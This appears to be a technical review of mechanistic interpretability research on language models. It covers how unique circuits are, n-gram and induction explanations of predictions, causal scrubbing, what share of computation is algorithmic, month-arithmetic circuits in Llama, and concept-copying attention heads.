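A network that detects whether exactly one of two switches is on could check for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two rules always give the same answer, and a network with spare neurons could contain parts that fit each rule. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions and listed every possible explanation. They found multiple error-free circuits, multiple interpretations of each circuit, and multiple algorithms that matched the same network. The number of valid explanations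 grew rapidly with network size.

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia models. They used a copying task in which the model reads A B C D, some other tokens and then A B C, and has to predict D. An automatic method searched for circuits separately for rare tokens, common tokens and several groups in between, repeating each search three times and producing 75 circuits in total.

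In Pythia-1.4B, most of the difference between circuits for different frequency groups came from the search used to find them. Two circuits for different groups had on average 37% of their combined connections in common, and two circuits from separate searches within the same group had only 39% in common. Connections that appeared for only one group also helped with the other groups at least 81% as much as with their own. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups' circuits were enough to preserve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

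Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The method correctly found different circuits for the two cues.

These results partly answer the objection, because many different lists of connections can describe one mechanism. They also weaken some arguments against universality. If two searches in the same model can produce circuits that share 39% of their connections, a similar difference between two models is not evidence that they work differently. But the results don't show which algorithm the shared mechanism follows, and copying is one of the simplest tasks a language model does.

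In some cases, several circuits may all be right, because backup heads can do the same job as the main ones.

Stricter tests can also rule out some of the alternatives. When testing a circuit, many studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, instead of only those that belong to the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which could let many wrong circuits pass.

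A more demanding test is to use the proposed algorithm to predict something new, as researchers did with the circuit for nested brackets. A correct prediction makes the explanation more credible, although a different algorithm could lead to the same prediction.

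## What fraction of a language model's computation is algorithmic?

There is no accepted number because researchers have counted different things. Suppose a model has 100 attention heads, two of which copy. In a text of 100 tokens, these two heads raise the probability of the right token at 30 positions, but at 15 of those the model would have predicted it without them. The algorithmic share is then 2% of the heads, 30% of the predictions, or 15% if we count only the predictions that depend on copying.

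Researchers have measured shares of predictions, loss, components, weights and prompts. Most of these studies measure how much of a model people can explain or imitate rather than how much of it is algorithmic.

### Matching a model's predictions by counting

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. Before neural networks, engineers predicted text by counting which tokens had followed each run. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested how often such counts give the same next-token prediction as a transformer. The main model had 160 million parameters and learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The counts came from the same stories.

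Each of Nguyen's rules looks at up to seven of the latest tokens. It can keep a token, drop it or let any other token take its place. For a story that continues "Roxy loved to", one rule looks for a full stop, then any token, then "loved to". The probability it gives to a next token $t$ is

$$R(t) = \frac{\text{times the pattern was followed by } t}{\text{times the pattern was followed by anything}} .$$

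If the pattern occurred 1,000 times in the training stories and "play" came next 600 times (these counts are invented), the rule would assign "play" a probability of 0.6. The rule and the model both predicted "play", but the story continued with "climb".

For each prediction, Nguyen chose from 378 rules the one whose probabilities came closest to the model's. The chosen rule had the same top token as the model in 78–79% of cases, depending on the measure of closeness. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the best figure was 68%.

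These figures are inflated because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's output. Chosen this way, a set with one rule predicting each token in the vocabulary would match the model's top choice every time. A single rule fixed in advance, which used the longest recent run of tokens found in the training data, matched the model 57% of the time on the stories and 44% on Wikipedia.

A rule can also match the model's top token but differ on the others. For example, if the model gives "play" 0.6 and "climb" 0.4, while the rule gives "play" 0.6 and "swim" 0.4, they put 40% of the probability on different tokens. On the stories, the average difference from the model was 27% for the best rule and 47% for the single fixed rule.

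Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the model works by counting. A table of counts would continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because the phrase is common. A model could give the same answer by retrieving a fact about France, which would also help it answer a question worded in a new way. Nguyen treats the model as a black box and calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations, because the method doesn't predict which rule will fit.

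Whether these rules are algorithmic is also debatable. An induction head uses evidence from the prompt, so it works on any tokens, whereas Nguyen's rules require a table of what followed each pattern in the training data. Looking up an entry is a matching procedure, but the table contains much information about English and the world.

### What happens to these patterns during training?

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, predicted the probability a model gives to a word from three quantities: the word's frequency, its probability given the four words before it, and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words. They tested more than 1,400 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using sentences that were not in the training data.

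At their peak, the three quantities explained 86–98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. The peak came early in training, when the models relied most on how common each word is. The share explained then fell, most of all in the largest models, whose scores on standard benchmarks were starting to exceed those of the smaller models. A high share can therefore be a sign that a model hasn't learned much yet. After the first steps of training, the share never fell below 50%.

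The models' predictions also correlated most strongly with single-word frequencies at first, then with counts of two-word sequences, and so on up to five words. Nguyen found a similar progression on the children's stories.

The same work illustrates why matching outputs is weak evidence about mechanisms. Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer and two models without attention, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities from the three architectures had a correlation of at least 0.93. The models therefore made very similar predictions, although only the transformer could have used attention heads.

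There is also some evidence of counting inside models. Michaelov and colleagues cite work by Chang and Bergen, who found circuits for two-token statistics in Pythia models. These circuits persisted throughout training but seemed to become less effective and less distinct. Nobody has shown that such circuits produce most of the predictions that a table of counts can match.

### Building a language model from copying and counting

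Researchers can build a model that does little but copy and count, then see how well it predicts text, instead of looking for those operations in a transformer. *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-head Ngram Models* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2024) combines n-gram counts with a hand-built induction head, which searches the prompt for earlier passages that resemble the current one and uses what followed them to predict the next token.

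On the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, this model predicted the next token correctly 42.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for GPT-2. In a second comparison, it scored 50.3% and Llama 2 7B scored 64.4%. In both comparisons, the model got about four fifths as many tokens right by copying and counting as the neural model did.

That doesn't mean four fifths of what GPT-2 computes is copying and counting. The two models may get different tokens right, and they may use different methods on the tokens they both get right. A predictable "the" also counts as much toward accuracy as the answer to a hard question.

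The hand-built model doesn't only match tokens either. It uses a small neural network, trained to imitate a larger one, to recognise passages that are similar but not identical. Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* that a later version improves on other interpretable models by up to 25 percentage points. Some of the model's accuracy therefore comes from a component that can't be read directly.

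*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead added ready-made copying heads to ordinary models. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the most recent token or tokens and predict what came next. In a transformer with about 340 million parameters, they reduced perplexity by 6.7%, or about 0.07 nats per token. Transformers of this size therefore don't seem to learn all the copying that would improve their predictions, so the amount of copying a text allows is a poor guide to how much a model does.

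### How much loss does the induction hypothesis explain?

Redwood Research developed a stricter test called causal scrubbing. A hypothesis about a circuit implies that certain information doesn't matter to certain components. Researchers replace all of that information at once with activity from a different, randomly chosen text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict as well as before.

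*Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads* applies this test to the two induction heads of a two-layer model without MLP neurons. When both heads received a different text, the loss on the test tokens rose from 0.160 to 0.213. The score for a hypothesis is the share of this increase that it avoids:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{0.213 - \text{loss under the hypothesis}}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

The simplest hypothesis was the textbook account. The induction head's keys come only from the previous-token head, and its queries and values come only from the tokens themselves. This recovered 35% of the increase, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then allowed more and more information through:

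| What the hypothesis allows | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| The textbook account | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, with their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Keys and queries that use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Allowance in the queries for first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token | 86% |
| Exceptions to the previous-token head's usual pattern | 89% |

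When its parts were tested separately, the textbook account did well on what the heads copy (90%), fairly well on the keys (79%), and poorly on the queries (51%). The induction heads may respond more strongly when two successive tokens match than when only one does. The circuit that D'Angelo and colleagues analyzed also gives more weight to earlier passages that match several recent tokens.

The exceptions in the last row show that even a toy model can be irregular. When the tokenizer splits "I've" so that the apostrophe has its own tokens, the previous-token head attends from "ve" past the apostrophe to "I". It also behaves unusually after "a" or "an", and at full stops and the word "to". The researchers covered these cases with a short list of rules they knew was incomplete.

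The recovery figures, including the 89%, are shares of the difference that the heads make to the loss, not shares of the whole model. The test covered only positions where the current token was one after which induction tends to help, and the share recovered was lower over all tokens. Even at the chosen positions, the heads make a modest difference. A loss of 0.160 corresponds to a typical probability of 85% for the right token, and a loss of 0.213 to 81%.

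The size of the gap can also give a poor explanation a high score. The researchers ran a similar test on a small model that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. One hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss but left the model with a loss of 1.22, while always giving the average probability would have produced a loss of 0.57. The score was high because the fully scrubbed model made very confident mistakes and had an even higher loss.

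In a later comment on *Causal Scrubbing*, the post that introduced the method, a coauthor wrote that it had been a substantial mistake to think they knew what "loss explained" means. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but the lower scores could mean that it was either good enough or nearly useless. The coauthor proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs that fool the model.

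In a review of the work, the same author wrote that the team stopped working on interpretability partly because of these results, and suggested that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. A commenter was more hopeful about circuits and worried that the test was too strict. They disagree partly about how much detail an explanation needs. The textbook account of induction identifies the main route through the model but leaves out information the heads use.

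### What does every attention head do?

A model has a fixed number of heads, but counting the algorithmic ones can be hard because the same head may match both tokens and meanings. In the two-layer model above, the researchers identified six of the 16 heads: one previous-token head, two induction heads and three that attend to copies of the current token. One of these three also attended from "GOP" to "Democratic" and "Party", which are related to it in meaning but aren't copies of it.

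In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tried to describe every head in GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits a model's activity into features that are each only occasionally active. From the features each head contributed to most, they estimated that at least 90% of the 144 heads have several unrelated roles. Listing one role per head would therefore leave out much of what the heads do.

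Measurements of single heads lead to the same conclusion. Copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the direct effect of GPT-2 small's head 10.7, while succession accounts for about 38% of the benefit of Pythia-1.4B's successor head on ordinary text. Counting both heads as "explained" would hide this difference. The name circuit includes 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%, but these heads play their roles in the circuit on one kind of sentence, and many may do something else on other text.

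The count also depends on a cutoff. Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly 30 of 1,024, had a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3, and some scored as high as 0.98. A stricter cutoff would give a lower count.

### One model, several fractions

The ordinary billion-parameter model in the HAPAX study, in which a second model got no training signal from predictable repetitions, shows how far the denominators can diverge. Three shares for this one model are:

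| What we count | Share |
|---|---|
| Attention heads with a prefix-matching score above 80% (12 of 128) | 9% |
| Weights in the model's layers that belong to these heads | about 3% |
| Training tokens that repetition could predict (13.2 of 41.7 billion) | 31.7% |

The second share follows from the first, because attention has only about a third of the weights in such a model's layers and the MLPs have the rest.

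None of these figures is the fraction of computation that is copying. Each head runs at every position, so a few heads can help predict a large share of the tokens. Weaker induction heads may also help, and the strong ones may have other roles. Many of the repeated pairs are common ones such as "of the", which a model can predict without using the earlier occurrence. The 31.7% also excludes positions where an earlier match points to the wrong token, although an induction head is active there too.

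Measuring by loss gives yet another answer. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model had a loss of 2.67 on held-out text, while the HAPAX model, which copied much less, had a loss of 3.76. A control model trained with the same number of tokens masked at random had a loss of 2.70, so the smaller training signal explains little of the difference. If the whole gap of 1.09 nats came from the 31.7% of tokens that were repeated, the HAPAX model's loss on those tokens would be about 3.4 nats higher on average, which means it would typically give the right token about one-thirtieth of the probability that the ordinary model does.

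This gap probably overstates the value of copying. The HAPAX model got worse at continuing repeated natural text during training, and Şahin and colleagues suggest that training increasingly discouraged repetition. The loss therefore reflects the model's avoidance of repetition as well as its inability to copy.

### Explaining one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines when individual MLP weights matter across all the text a model might see, whereas most circuit research starts with a task and looks for the components involved. The study used two weight-sparse models, in which 98–99% of the weights are zero, and two ordinary dense models.

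The researchers set each sampled weight to zero, one at a time, and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. They gave these passages to the language model Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions. Each function was a guess at a rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is a digit".

To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. With $L_0$ for the normal loss, $L_{\text{off}}$ for the loss without the weight and $L_f$ for the loss with the weight restored under rule $f$,

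$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0} .$$

In a second test, they restored the weight only where the rule did not apply. A good rule has high recovery in the first test and low recovery in the second.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it only at digits lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovering 0.9 of the increase. Restoring it everywhere except at digits lowers the loss to 2.3409, recovering 0.1. The rule's score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9. The pass mark was 0.75, and a rule could apply to no more than half of all positions, because a rule that always applied would recover the whole increase without showing where the weight matters.

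The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On one new sample | Reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

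The last column is the most trustworthy, since many weights have such small effects that a good score can occur by chance. The other published summaries are more favourable. The paper's abstract gives 12–31% for the sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns. An earlier conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, both from a single new sample.

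Including weights that are zero would greatly change the answer. A weight of zero does nothing, so in a sense it needs no explanation. If 99% of a model's weights are zero and we can explain 15% of the rest, we have explained 99.15% of its weights, but we learn almost nothing from that figure about how the model makes predictions.

About a quarter of the sparse models' weights with large effects passed the strictest test. One weight in the Python model mattered almost only at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that seemed to detect numbers had nine nonzero input weights, several of which mattered for numbers of different lengths. In the story model, the weights of one neuron separated verbs of speech from verbs of thought. A weight can therefore pass the test without being part of an algorithmic circuit.

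The method also shows when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Most of the rules checked the current token against a short list, and even the longer ones rarely used more than two or three neighbouring tokens. Such rules could not easily describe a weight that matters only inside an open string, for example. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore consider their results a lower bound on what the method could find.

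The results also depend on the language model that writes the rules. Stronger models wrote more rules that passed, and the rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four networks stayed the same. The comparison between sparse and dense models is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

### Separating memorisation from general computation

Researchers can also divide a model's weights by how widely the model uses them, without explaining each one. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) does this using the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction.

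A memorised passage depends on precise weights, so changing them in the wrong direction can sharply increase the loss on that passage. Different passages depend on different directions. If the loss has a curvature of 100 along some direction on one passage out of 10,000, and zero on the others, its average curvature along that direction is 0.01. A direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of 1 each time, averages 1. Over a large sample of text, the directions used for memorisation should therefore look flat, while widely used ones keep a moderate curvature.

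To estimate these averages, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. They wrote each MLP weight matrix as a sum of simple components,

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top ,$$

where $v_j$ is a direction in the layer's input, $u_i$ is a direction in its output, and $C_{ij}$ is how strongly the matrix connects them. They then ranked the components by estimated curvature. At the input to one MLP, the flattest half of the directions were 23.1% more active on memorised text than on other text. The most curved tenth were 26% more active on the other text.

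Next, they removed the flattest components. The edited model recited much less of its training data but still did well on logical reasoning and on questions whose answers were in the prompt. It got worse at recalling facts from memory and at arithmetic.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic is damaged because even sums the model hasn't memorised rely on specialised directions in the weights that it seldom uses for anything else. This is surprising if we expect algorithmic computation to be the general part of a model, but it fits the evidence that large models add with many narrow heuristic neurons. A computation can follow a mathematical rule and still use weights with curvature similar to that of the weights used for memorised text.

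Another possible explanation is that arithmetic requires an exact answer, so a small disturbance can ruin it even if the main procedure survives, whereas logical reasoning may tolerate more noise. Merullo and colleagues also found that performance fell most on the tasks that had strongly activated the removed components, which favours their explanation but doesn't rule out this one. Under either explanation, the share of a model's weights in curved directions doesn't measure how much of the model is algorithmic.

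### How often does tracing a prompt help?

The best-known figure for a model closer to those people use is an informal estimate from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew attribution graphs, which show the features active on a single prompt and their estimated effects on one another and on the answer. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

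The one-quarter figure is how often the research method succeeded. The researchers chose the prompts and judged what counted as insight, so different prompts or standards could give a different figure. They said that even in successful cases they had captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

Many of the successful graphs also don't describe algorithms. The graphs for addition involve last digits and rough sizes, but others involve features for places, diseases or rhyming words. If half of the successful graphs described algorithmic procedures, they would cover an eighth of the prompts, and each graph would still be incomplete. The method might also have missed many simple procedures in the remaining three quarters of the prompts.

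### The range that the evidence allows

The evidence is compatible with an algorithmic fraction anywhere from a few per cent to well over half. The low figures come from counting components with a known role, such as the copying heads that make up about 3% of the weights in one model's layers. The high figures come from comparing outputs. For example, a large set of counting rules can reproduce up to 79% of a model's top predictions on children's stories. More precise measurements wouldn't make the figures agree, because they are shares of different things, such as weights and predictions.

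A narrower definition that excludes rules needing a huge table of English word sequences would lower the top of the range. The best-measured candidate would then be copying from the prompt, which could predict about a third of the tokens in the HAPAX training data. Addition, counting and similar procedures would add to this share, but nobody has measured how often predicting ordinary text requires them.

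Researchers also tend to choose simple tasks with clear answers, in models small enough to study. This probably makes algorithmic circuits seem more common than they are. For example, the addition circuit in Llama-3-8B has a faithfulness of 0.97 on addition prompts, but if one token in 1,000 were the answer to a sum, the circuit would account for less than 0.1% of the model's predictions.

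## How far can a circuit be read without knowing human concepts?

Imagine an analyst who knows mathematics and has a model's weights, but knows nothing about people. The analyst can run the model on any input, ablate its parts and patch its activations. Each token is only a number, so "August" might be token 6,287, with no spelling and no meaning. (The model could also generate endless text for the analyst to study. Anyone who deciphered enough of it would pick up human concepts along the way, so the question is how much the analyst can read before that.)

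An analyst who didn't know what the tokens mean could read an induction head easily, because its rule depends only on positions and matches. The small networks that add modulo 113 would be harder. The analyst could discover that 113 tokens form a cycle and that the network adds positions on it, and could identify zero, because adding it changes nothing. But the analyst couldn't tell which of the other 112 tokens people call "one", because counting round the cycle in steps of any of them would fit the network's answers equally well.

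Many circuits in large models combine steps like these with steps that depend on human concepts. For example, answering a question about the calendar can involve both.

### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the neurons it uses for ordinary addition, and later layers turn 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle and could in principle answer by moving halfway round from August.

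The model's errors suggest that it doesn't calculate by moving around a circle. On a circle, going from December to January is a step like any other, but the model answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, 68% when it was between 13 and 24, and 31% when it was higher. The circle is also missing where the calculation happens. At the final position, probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22–25, although the answer is already present in layer 18.

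Attention copies the "six" to the final position around layer 15, and information about August arrives by layer 18. In that layer, the 28 MLP neurons from the section on addition do most of the adding. Their clusters have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but not 12. For 6 + 8, the cluster with period 10 gives the last digit, 4, and the cluster with period 20 separates 14 from 4 and 24.

Each neuron multiplies two values. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one value comes mainly from the starting month, day or hour, and the other from the number to add. In one of these neurons, the first value is large for hours that are multiples of five, such as 15:00, and the second is large for additions of six or eleven hours. Two other neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Ablating only these two moved probability from the correct month to the months next to it.

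The table shows accuracy when Feucht and colleagues ablated all 28 neurons, and when they ablated every other neuron in the same MLP instead:

| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | With only the 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months, adding up to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays, adding up to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours, adding up to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% |

### Swapping sums and months

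If the model turns the months question into a sum, its result should be interchangeable with the result of a plain sum. To test this, the researchers saved the part of the residual stream that holds the result of "6+8=" and patched it into questions about months. The model tended to answer "February" rather than "14". Over many such sums, it gave the predicted month about as often as it answers ordinary months questions correctly.

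They also patched in the other direction, putting the result from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. The model then tended to answer 14 (8 + 6) or, oddly, 114. It gave the predicted number, with or without an extra hundred, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but after patching they produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced them to the same month. The extra hundred may appear because sums about months are too small to need a hundreds digit, so the patched result doesn't clearly specify one.

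This test can also show where a wrong answer comes from. The model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but patching its internal result into an addition problem gives the correct total, 30. For the months questions the model got wrong, 63% of interventions produced the right sum, close to the rate for months questions in general. Most of the errors therefore probably happen after the addition, when the model converts the sum into a month.

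Llama-3.1-8B also did worse on explicit questions such as "What is (20 + 10) mod 12?" than on questions about months with sums in the same range, so it doesn't seem to have a reliable general procedure for remainders that it could apply to months.

### What the analyst could recover

The analyst could find most of this with the same experiments, but would describe it differently:

| Step | What the analyst could find | What requires the calendar |
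|---|---|---|
| August to 8 | twelve tokens act like the numbers 1 to 12 | that they are months, and why this one is eighth |
| 6 + 8 = 14 | the circles, the neurons and the result | nothing |
| 14 to February | 2, 14 and 26 lead to the same token | why the cycle has 12 members |

The analyst could even write down the full conversion table, with entries such as "token 6,287 acts as 8". The analyst needs the calendar only to name the circuit's first and last steps and to explain why the table looks as it does. The months circuit is therefore in the same class as addition, which is algorithmic once someone supplies a short table.

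Human readers don't fully understand the last step either. Feucht and colleagues showed that later layers convert 14 into February, but didn't work out how. They also studied only one model, and only questions that count forwards.

Knowing the calendar can even be a disadvantage. For weekdays, the researchers first assumed that Monday was 1, as it is for many people. When they patched results from weekday questions into sums, the answers were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5. When they set the circles directly in another experiment, the results best fit Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2.

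The two numberings partly agree if only the last digit matters. If Monday is 5 and the count continues, the next Saturday is 10 and the next Monday is 12. But a last digit of 5 would then mean both Monday and the Thursday of the following week. The researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the weekdays. The analyst would face the same puzzle, but would not have started with the wrong assumption.

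### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The months circuit needs a table with only a few entries, but other circuits carry information that would need one the size of a dictionary. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, introduced in the first section, describes two sets of copying heads, one for tokens and one for word meanings.

Feucht and colleagues found the second set of heads using words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". They looked for heads whose output, just before the model had to produce "w", also made "ax" more likely one step later. Such a head probably carries the whole word, not only its first token. They found the token-copying heads by using random tokens and measuring each head's effect on the next token.

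Token heads and concept heads attend to different positions. When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", which is split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane", where the model has processed the whole word.

In the ablations described earlier, Llama-2-7b needed the token heads to copy nonsense and the concept heads to translate, but either set was enough to copy ordinary English words. When the researchers removed 32 token heads from Llama-3-8b and had it copy a short Python loop, it wrote a one-line expression with the same meaning. OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly to the two Llama models, but removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b had less clear effects.

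The information in the concept heads doesn't seem to be specific to one language. The researchers ran Llama-2-7b on a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched the outputs of its top 80 concept heads into a prompt that translates another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". Patching function vector heads instead changed the output language but not the concept. The two groups overlap, though, since the top concept head in both Llama models was also the top function vector head.

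The wiring of a concept head is fairly simple, even to an analyst who knows no human concepts. The head attends to the end of a group of tokens and copies a vector forward. By patching, the analyst could also find which groups are interchangeable and sort them into classes. But the analyst could state the rule "copy the meaning" only as a very long list of classes, which wouldn't show what the members of each class have in common.

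### Relations without names

The analyst could still find a good deal of order in that list. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up the output-value matrices of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b. They used the total to transform the model's vectors for words, which brings out the information that these heads copy. They then tested analogies such as

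$$\text{Athens} - \text{Greece} + \text{China} \approx \text{Beijing}.$$

For analogies of this kind, the word nearest to the result was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. The same method with token heads worked better for spelling changes, such as "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing".

An analyst who didn't know what a capital city was could therefore notice that many pairs of tokens are separated by nearly the same vector, and conclude that the pairs share a relation. Some properties of a relation even follow from the mathematics. If a single vector $v$ turned every word into its opposite, adding it twice would lead back to the first word, so $2v = 0$ and $v$ would have to be zero. Because no such vector can represent "opposite", Feucht and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on that relation.

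But the researchers took the pairs from lists that people had written, put a suitable phrase such as "She travelled to" before each word, and searched for the answer only among words from the same task. An analyst without human concepts would have to find the pairs among all possible combinations of tokens, which would be much harder. Even then, the analyst could not tell that one relation is about government and another about spelling.

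### Is arithmetic separate from language?

If a model handled arithmetic and language in separate circuits, an analyst could study the arithmetic circuits without understanding the language ones. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) tested for this separation using ten tasks in five open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they used gradients to estimate how much each connection mattered and kept the top 2.5% as the circuit. They then measured how faithfully a circuit from one task could perform another.

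The table shows five of the tasks in Qwen3-8B. "Spelling out" means turning an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3" into words without calculating it, and "categories" means continuing a phrase such as "roses, and other" with "flower".

| Circuit from | Sums in numerals | Sums in words | Spelling out | Verb agreement | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
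| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Categories | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

The circuits for sums written in numerals and sums written in words are nearly interchangeable, although the inputs share few tokens. This fits the finding that the same 28 neurons add plain numbers and months. The arithmetic circuits are almost useless for verb agreement and categories. The broad pattern was similar in the other four models.

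The separation is weaker in the opposite direction. The circuit for categories scored 0.29 on sums in numerals, nearly half the score of the circuit found on those sums. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding circuits scored 0.34 and 0.58. The circuit for spelling out also scored fairly well on sums, perhaps because a fixed size of 2.5% includes connections that the task doesn't need. The separation became clearer when Kisako and colleagues used the smallest circuit that kept 85% of each task's performance.

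Another test for a shared circuit used the skill where language and arithmetic seem most alike, working out which parts of an expression belong together. One task asked which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and the other asked for the main word of the innermost phrase in sentences such as "many students study". In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for each task scored no higher than 0.18 on the other. The circuit for finding the first step also did poorly on the sums themselves, so the model may not work out the order of operations as a separate step.

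Low overlap doesn't prove that two circuits are independent, because a few shared connections could matter a lot. Kisako and colleagues used only one method to find circuits, wrote their prompts in English, and looked mainly at the first token of each answer. They also chose tasks they already knew to be arithmetic or linguistic. Their results suggest that an analyst could study much of a model's arithmetic separately, but finding it without knowing which tasks are arithmetic would be another problem.

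### When geometry looks like meaning

Researchers who know what words mean can also see meaning in behaviour that a simpler rule would explain. Park and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", on a 4 × 4 grid and gave a model a long random walk on it, a sequence in which each word is a grid neighbour of the one before. As the walk went on, the model predicted valid next words, and its internal vectors for the words came to form the same grid. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had given the words new meanings from the context and was using those meanings to predict the next word.

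Arditi (2026) proposed a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, the two must be neighbours, so an induction head that predicts "bird" after the next "apple" is always predicting a valid step, even without a map of the grid.

By the end of the walk, Llama-3.1-8B gave valid next words a total probability of about 0.90. Arditi found that ablating the top 32 induction heads lowered this to about 0.40, ablating the top 32 previous-token heads lowered it to about 0.30, and ablating 32 random heads lowered it only to about 0.85. The grid remained without the induction heads but broke up without the previous-token heads.

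Previous-token heads could produce the grid as a side effect, because they add information about the previous word, which is always a neighbour. Averaged over many visits, the vector for word $i$ becomes roughly

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j ,$$

where $e_i$ is the word's original vector and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. Arditi applied this formula once to random vectors, and a clear grid appeared.

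Suppose the original vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, as random high-dimensional vectors nearly are. Two adjacent words in the middle of the grid, with four neighbours each, then have a cosine similarity of 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4, because each word's vector now includes a quarter of the other's original vector. Two middle words that are diagonal to each other share two neighbours, which gives 0.125 / 1.25 = 0.1. Words three or more steps apart have a similarity of 0. Words closer together on the grid therefore have more similar vectors, even though no word has gained a new meaning.

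The formula leaves out most of what a real model does. It also doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the walk, even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

Other experiments suggest that models often can't use the grid for anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a random walk, followed by examples of a rule such as "name the word two steps down". On the 4 × 4 grid, the models got about 40% right. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The models also struggled to continue a walk when a few formatting tokens separated it from their answer, although the grid in their internal vectors was just as accurate. The researchers call a representation "inert" if it is present but plays no causal role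 in the response.

Some evidence, however, suggests that the model uses information in the grid. The blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* by jackransome reports an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B that removed three directions containing most of the grid from the residual stream. The probability on valid next words fell from 89% to 70%, while removing three random directions had no noticeable effect.

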